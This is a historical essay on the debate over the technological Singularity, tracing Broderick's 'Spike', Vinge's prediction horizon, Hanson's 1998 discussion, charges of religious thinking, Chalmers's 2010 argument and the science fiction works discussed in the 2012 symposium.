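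This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote elsewhere. Nobody reaches a receding horizon, so it can't have a date, but Broderick gave dates for the Spike and two years later predicted an asymptote. Vinge saw the difficulty when the list discussed the same question that September. He agreed that people who became superhuman might experience the change as a moving horizon, but he preferred "singularity" because "horizon" suggested the kind of change that human minds had always adapted to.

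Sandberg replied that the list's usage worked well because the thread was about speed, not prediction horizons. In January 1999 he was still using "spike" for a takeover by a few, adding "sorry Damien", and he placed Vinge closer to the swell. But Vinge had said in Hanson's 1998 discussion that he expected a very fast transition, although he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

### Does a swell look like a spike?

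The dispute came back in February 2001, when the philosopher Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, called himself "something of a Singularity skeptic". In *The non-existence of posthumans*, More (2001) expected "a powerful swell, rather than a sudden spike". In *That swell spike*, Broderick (2001) answered that the difference was a matter of perspective. He had come up with the metaphor while sketching curves that covered thousands of years, and he thought More's swell would probably look like a spike on any graph covering more than a century.

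He was right about the graph. If a quantity doubles every 25 years for 1,000 years, it doubles four times in the last century, so it starts that century at one-sixteenth of its final value. About 94 per cent of the total rise happens in those hundred years, and half happens in the last 25.

However, anyone who had drawn the graph earlier would have seen the same thing. If it stopped at year 600, about 94 per cent of the rise would fall between years 500 and 600, and people living then might have thought they were on the Spike. On a logarithmic scale, the same figures make a straight line. The shape of the graph depends on its scale and where it ends, but people always have 25 years to react to each doubling.

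A long graph also hides the difference that Clemmensen and Sandberg were arguing about. On a chart 20 centimetres wide that covers 1,000 years, a ten-year transition takes up two millimetres and a one-week transition less than a hundredth of a millimetre, so both would look almost vertical. But in ten years a government can pass laws and people can learn new trades, while in a week hardly anyone could do anything.

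Broderick and More held similar views on how fast the change would come. Broderick said he was agnostic about whether it would happen overnight, because he didn't know how long "the balkiness of the world" would delay each upgrade. He hoped the Spike would feel from the inside like a swell that people could surf. More has remained interested in what might slow the change. In 2025 his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, ran essays called *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*.

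Sandberg had called the spike "elitist" because it starts with a tiny group. Samantha Atkins (2001), another member, replied that the result would be much the same whether a few people shot out of sight or the masses rose just as steeply. That might be true of the technology in the end, but a small group acting alone could decide what the machines are for before anyone else had a say.

### Hanson's discussion of 1998

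Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Good, Moravec and Drexler were among those who didn't comment. An open debate on the Extropians list followed from 6 to 20 September. Eight of the comments reappeared in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* as a chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

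Broderick used his comment to separate three meanings of the Singularity, which he took from Sandberg:

- In the Transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable, by enhancing themselves or by uploading.
- The Inflexion Point is the middle of one enormous S-curve, where progress stops speeding up and starts to slow.
- The Prediction Horizon is the limit of useful forecasting.

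Broderick took Vinge to mean only the Prediction Horizon. He also repeated Sandberg's warning that many discussions of the Transcension stop at the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, because the prospect is so overwhelming. Sandberg compared this to a believer ending an argument by invoking the will of God, and thought it left people feeling helpless. Broderick wanted people to start thinking and arguing publicly about the outcome at once, while they could still influence it.

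But he found it hard not to make predictions beyond the horizon. He wrote that perhaps none of the lessons of history would apply after the Spike, except for game theory and the laws of physics. Then he predicted that ordinary people with endless lives would take up science for pleasure. Yudkowsky had complained about this sort of passage the year before.

The physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford wrote only two paragraphs. He said that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, because nothing works perfectly and power supplies fail. Take the hyperbolic growth equation, dx/dt = kx², which reaches infinity after twenty years if x starts at 1 and k is 0.05. Now subtract a term for resistance:

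dx/dt = kx² − cx³.

Growth now stops at x = k/c, which is 100 if c is 0.0005. So Benford was right that resistance can remove the infinity, but the resistance has to grow faster than x². Resistance proportional to x² would slow growth and postpone the asymptote, unless it was strong enough to prevent growth altogether. Change can still be rapid without the infinity. In this example, x reaches 50 only about eleven months later than it would without resistance, and it rises from 10 to 50 in about two years.

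Vinge agreed with Benford that nothing had to become infinite. When another commentator, Peter McCluskey, objected to the name, Vinge accepted that its suggestion of infinity was probably its greatest weakness. Benford thought superhuman beings would still depend on everyone else for their physical safety and supplies, but Vinge disagreed because he expected them to have their own infrastructure before long.

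The philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted to remove unpredictability from the definition of the Singularity. He thought people were using the word for three separate claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came next. This left it unclear whether there would have been a Singularity if the first two came true and the third failed. Bostrom also thought the third claim discouraged people from thinking, because if nothing they did now had foreseeable consequences after the Singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well.

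Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a good fraction of the speed of light, and that economics would explain some of what competing superintelligences did. He thought the values of the first superintelligence would shape everything that followed, so people who knew what its builders valued could predict a good deal. He allowed that a superintelligence might end up with the wrong values, but only if its builders made a serious mistake. His forecast is much less reliable if such mistakes are easy to make. The argument against putting unpredictability into the definition still holds, because people can't try to avoid the mistake unless they can foresee some of its consequences.

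Vinge also moderated his position on this. He still felt instinctively that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, with far better intuition underneath. He was ready to defend the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

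He also named a symptom to watch for. He thought the Singularity was likely if the most powerful systems became less deterministic and more like living things, perhaps within ten or fifteen years. If programmers kept building large systems by conventional software engineering, complexity would probably defeat them and there would be no Singularity. His prediction was a good one, since neural networks, which learn from examples, took off fourteen years later.

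In the open debate, Hanson criticized Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings. He argued that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without computers doubling in speed three times as often, so adding more minds didn't seem to speed up progress as the series assumed. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series only as an illustration of feedback, not as a technical argument. He said he believed in the Singularity because he thought he could build the machine himself. He expected to need less than five years, given hardware equal to a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

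On 16 September, Hanson gave up his hope that Vinge's concept would be specific enough to hold everyone's attention. He concluded that Vinge just meant "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had strong opinions about when this would happen and how quickly the changes would follow, but he had left them out of the concept. Hanson was a little hard on him, because earlier that day Vinge had ranked a very fast transition as the most likely outcome and no Singularity at all as the second most likely. But Hanson had identified a real weakness, because a looser definition is harder to object to and people learn less by agreeing with it.

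### The charge of religious thinking

Broderick had himself raised the comparison with religion in 1998. He regretted that the dates for the Spike fell so close to those of superstitious prophecies, and asked whether the idea might be a cargo cult. During the open debate, Yudkowsky joked about the comparison in an account written in biblical verse, in which the Singularity appears to each expert in the terms of his own profession.

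The charge sounded more serious coming from Sandberg, who was hardly hostile to radical technology. In 1999 he objected to a mixture of millennial excitement and technological determinism that left believers certain something enormous would happen within their lifetimes. They could dismiss any counterargument by saying that superintelligent beings would be too clever for present-day reasoning to apply. He thought this outlook also reduced a complicated process to a single thing and made people forget that they might change the future by analysing it.

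Vinge was wary of the same pattern in himself. He felt a strong sympathy with Yudkowsky's claim that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. He then noticed that many successful ideologies had claimed both things about themselves, whether or not it was true, though he added that sometimes it is.

Charles Stross, the British science fiction writer, gave the fullest defence of the Singularity in the same 2001 thread as More. Another novelist, Steve Stirling, had called it a thinly disguised version of the Rapture, the belief that Christ will carry believers up to heaven. Stross (2001) granted that many enthusiasts thought like that, but argued that the idea itself is a chain of testable assumptions. If thinking is a kind of computation, engineers may eventually build a machine that thinks as well as a person, and more hardware will make it think faster. That would bring very rapid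 improvements of a familiar kind rather than a Rapture. Stross saw a "big leap of faith" only in the further assumption that higher kinds of intelligence are possible, for which he said there was no evidence.

This answers Stirling well, since an idea can resemble a religious one and still be right. But it doesn't answer Sandberg, who objected to people protecting the idea from argument. His objection doesn't apply to Stross, who says which of his steps could fail.

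In June 2001 Broderick (2001) posted the opening of *Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE*, a review from *Asimov's Science Fiction*. Spinrad, a science fiction writer, called Vinge "the central prophet of a little cult". He credited Vinge with coining "the Spike", the one part of the idea that Broderick had named himself. He also complained that Broderick, a well-known science fiction writer, seemed to have forgotten that such speculation was a kind of science fiction.

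## What did Broderick's "Terrible Angels" add to the debate with Chalmers?

"Terrible Angels" appeared in a philosophy journal in 2012 as one of 26 replies to a paper by the Australian philosopher David Chalmers. It added some history of the idea of the Singularity but did not affect Chalmers's argument, because the two men were partly discussing different things. The reply was a later version of an essay on how science fiction writers had imagined the Singularity, which Broderick had published shortly before Spinrad complained in 2001 that Broderick seemed to have forgotten about science fiction.

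### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, first met the term "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a paper for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, set out to make the idea precise enough for philosophers to attack. He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the cleverest human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

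1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning things that keep intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers didn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would have made the conclusion nearly empty. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years, which now looks cautious.

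To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that engineers will eventually be able to simulate closely, and that if evolution could produce intelligence, people should be able to do so too. The second premise relies on people reaching AI by an extendible method, such as machine learning, which they could probably push a little further. The third premise, which describes the intelligence explosion, assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

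The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink. If successive machines improved by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, the total gain would never reach 20. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his definitions already exclude this, because each generation has to beat the last by at least some fixed amount. That answers the formal objection, but a critic can still doubt that machines will achieve the fixed gain every time. A fixed gain also doesn't determine when AI++ would arrive. If it were a hundred such gains away and each took a year, it would take a century, and the third premise would be false. Broderick's stack of S-curves likewise doesn't establish that each new curve will add enough or come soon enough.

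In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalls planning the symposium with Chalmers at a party after a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. The replies filled two special issues. By Chalmers's count, four contributors wholeheartedly expected a singularity, about seven wholeheartedly rejected the idea, and eleven or so, including Broderick, leaned towards it or discussed it sympathetically. About twelve of the articles were mainly about whether there would be a singularity, or AI at all. Chalmers classed Broderick's as a piece about connections to other fields, along with one on theology by the philosopher Eric Steinhart.

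### An opaque future

"Terrible Angels: The Singularity and Science Fiction" appears on pages 20 to 41 of the journal's volume 19. Broderick begins by contrasting old dreams of the future with the present. He then asks what would follow if Vinge were right and accelerating science were rushing people into a Singularity, "what I have called the Spike". Technological time would be a series of ever faster S-curves rather than an arrow or a cycle, a pairing he takes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Nobody could then work out what to expect, or deplore the next Chernobyl or Fukushima in advance, and only "opacity" would be left.

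But a series of S-curves is itself a pattern, and someone might forecast the overall rise quite well without knowing anything about the machines that will produce it. So the opacity must be about the machines. Engineers can study how a reactor might fail because they know how reactors work, but they can't do that for a technology nobody has invented, just as nobody could have done it for reactors in 1900. Acceleration reduces the warning we get, because inventions that would once have been fifty years away might be only five.

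The earlier essay, Broderick's *Terrible Angels: Science Fiction and the Singularity* (2000), appeared in Sandison and Dingley's *Histories of the Future*, a collection in honour of the scholar I. F. Clarke. In *Singular Futures* (1998), Broderick had told the Extropians list about a long piece for that book on the Singularity "(or varieties thereof)" in science fiction. The 2012 article can't be a straight reprint, because it mentions the 2011 Fukushima disaster and discusses Charles Stross's 2005 novel *Accelerando*.

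### Stine's curves

Broderick also cites a notorious attempt to forecast from steepening curves. In May 1961 the rocket engineer and writer G. Harry Stine accused his fellow writers of timidity in "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". Stine (1985) followed it with "Science Fiction is Still Too Conservative!" in *State of the Art*. When Broderick asked him in 1996 what he now thought, Stine ignored his failed forecasts and answered that science fiction was "STILL too conservative!"

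Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, posted the passage from *The Spike* on Stine's forecasts to the Extropians list. Stine's transport curve had vehicles reaching nearly infinite speed by 1982. His energy curve had a single person controlling as much power as the sun produces by 1981, about twenty trillion times what the whole world uses today. Broderick called the curves "totally bogus" because they joined four or five unrelated histories. He pointed out that athletes keep breaking records too, but nobody will ever run a mile in a tenth of a second. In the follow-up, Stine dropped the infinities and expected only that people a hundred years later would be numerous, rich and largely in control of nature.

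Stine's mistake is awkward for Broderick because Stine built his speed curve, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (an extract from the 1961 essay), much as Broderick built the Spike. In both, each device levels off, but the combined curve keeps getting steeper. Stine's combined curve then levelled off too. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 40,000 kilometres an hour in 1969, and nobody has travelled much faster since.

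Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, had recommended Stine's essay to the list because it contained many of the ideas behind the Singularity and was a warning against simple extrapolation. Broderick agreed, but thought a plausible future might resemble some of Stine's projections after another 50 or 100 years. That may be fair for wealth or computing power, but infinite speed will remain impossible however long we wait. This is less of a problem for Chalmers because his argument doesn't depend on extending a trend. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive, since the hard part was finding the right software.

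### Which stories are about a singularity?

Chalmers replied to Broderick in one paragraph. He found the links to science fiction fascinating and agreed that writers had put forward many of the key ideas long ago. But he noted that very few of the works Broderick discussed focus on machines that design better machines. He thought the closest was John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution", which he had already cited in a footnote to his 2010 paper. He found some of this recursion in Vinge's fiction, though less than one might expect. Most of the other works were about greater-than-human intelligence, which Chalmers considered important but short of a full singularity.

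The reply depends on a definition that Chalmers had openly chosen in 2010. He distinguished a loose sense of "singularity", in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He used the word for what he called the core sense, an intelligence explosion through recursive improvement. Broderick's Spike, as "Terrible Angels" describes it, is a singularity in the loose sense. Four of the works mentioned in the symposium show how much Broderick's and Chalmers's definitions differ.

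| Work | Change speeds up | Future becomes opaque | Machines design better machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heinlein, "Where To?" (1952) | Yes | No | No |
| Asimov, "The Last Question" (1956) | No | Partly | Yes, very slowly |
| Stross, *Accelerando* (2005) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the background |

The narrator of Campbell's (1932) *The Last Evolution* is the last machine of an obsolete type that created its own replacements. According to Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*, people have sunk into idleness when aliens invade, and the machines evolve in a single night to beat them. The story's point, that machines can improve far faster than living things, is very close to the intelligence explosion Good described 33 years later. But the story's future isn't opaque, since the narrator can explain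 what happened.

Awret refers readers to Broderick's article for Robert Heinlein's essay "Where To?". Black Gate describes the essay's graph of human achievement, which has no numbers and keeps getting steeper. Heinlein used the graph to argue that people were expecting too little, and then made definite predictions for the year 2000, so he can't have thought that date was beyond prediction. He had been more cautious in a 1946 letter, which Broderick (2002) offered the Extropians list as a precedent in *Heinlein (1946) on the Singularity*. Heinlein wrote that, without an atomic war, progress might speed up so much that "only short range predictions can hope to be reasonably accurate". Another list member objected that houses and cars had hardly changed since 1946. Broderick answered that the farther ahead people look, the harder it is to know which technologies will take off. The letter is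 a good precedent for the Spike, but Heinlein doesn't mention machines that improve themselves.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question", which Awret lists as another forerunner, each of the later great computers designs its own successor. This is recursive improvement, but a single step takes a million years or more. Chalmers could reasonably exclude the story because he requires the steps from AI to AI++ to take decades. It isn't a much better example for Broderick, because although people in the story can't understand the computers, they have ages to get used to them.

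*Accelerando* follows one family through the Singularity and comes closest to showing the Spike from the inside. According to Kirkus Reviews, it begins with Manfred Macx, an entrepreneur living just before machines overtake people, whose daughter Amber later uploads herself. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) attributes the change to computing power, which keeps growing exponentially until machines have converted much of the solar system's matter into computing material. Minds far beyond the human level come to run an economy that ordinary people can't take part in. Such minds could improve themselves, so the book's events can count as a singularity under both definitions. Chalmers's remark still holds only because he said that few works *focus* on recursion, and Stross is more interested in what the change does to the family.

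Poul Anderson's novel *Brain Wave* (1954), which SF Encyclopedia includes among the theme's precursors, is a clearer example of what Chalmers had in mind. The Earth drifts out of a region of space that had slowed everyone's nerve cells, and people and animals suddenly become much cleverer. Nobody designed the improvement, and it doesn't lead to another one.

### Where the two men disagree

The difference between the definitions matters because much of Chalmers's paper is about how to make a singularity go well, for instance by giving machines good values or confining them to a simulated world. Like Bostrom in 1998, he had to assume that people can foresee some of the consequences. Another contributor, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, took a position between this assumption and Broderick's opacity. According to Awret, Hutter thought that outsiders might not notice a singularity at all, but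 that present-day science could still study some features of a society of superintelligences.

Hanson came closest to defending change without a special role for recursion. He argued that culture, economic growth and the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade, were already increasing intelligence and would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that they would take too long. At that rate, scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++, which would be as far above humans as humans are above mice. If Chalmers is right, general progress could transform the world and make it hard to predict, as Broderick expected, without producing the superintelligence Chalmers was writing about.

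### Can fiction count as evidence?

Stories can show that someone had an idea by a certain date, and they can explore consequences that a short argument leaves out. Chalmers states his third premise in one line, while Campbell had to imagine what would become of the older machines. But stories can't show how likely an outcome is or how long it would take. Campbell's machines improve overnight and Asimov's take millions of years, in both cases to suit the plot.

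Fiction is an especially poor guide to whether the future is opaque. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that science fiction authors were coming up against "an opaque wall across the future". Their difficulty would be stronger evidence if they had previously been good at predicting the future. In Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, a novelist admits that practice doesn't make writers reliable forecasters. Authors also have to keep readers interested, and SF Encyclopedia recommends giving them at least one character they can sympathise with, so even a novel about incomprehensible minds is mostly about a character readers can understand.

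Broderick uses Stross's *Accelerando* to illustrate the Spike, but the novel's resemblance to his own ideas is not evidence that the two writers reached them separately. Stross argued about the Singularity on the Extropians list, and he thanks Broderick in the novel's acknowledgements.

*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places such speculation between two of the philosopher Karl Popper's categories, technological prediction and prophecy about the course of history. Chalmers's argument is closer to technological prediction because it depends on what people can build, and he names conditions that would stop them. Broderick's S-curves are closer to prophecy whenever he relies on the shape of past progress, but his seven routes to the Spike are claims about particular technologies, each of which can fail separately.

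### *Intelligence Unbound*

Two years after the symposium, Broderick and Blackford edited *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), a collection on uploaded and machine minds that reprints Chalmers's discussion of uploading. Uploading was one of Broderick's seven routes, but Chalmers was more concerned with whether anyone would survive it. If a machine scans a brain without harming it and runs a copy, the original person is still there, so the copy seems to be somebody else, and it is hard to see how destroying the original would change that. But if surgeons replace one per cent of the brain with equivalent circuits every month, the patient seems to survive each operation, and after a hundred months has become an upload. Chalmers couldn't decide which argument was right, but thought gradual replacement was the safer way to upload. In the same book, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci rejects both methods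 because he thinks consciousness is a biological process and a computer simulation of it would not be conscious.
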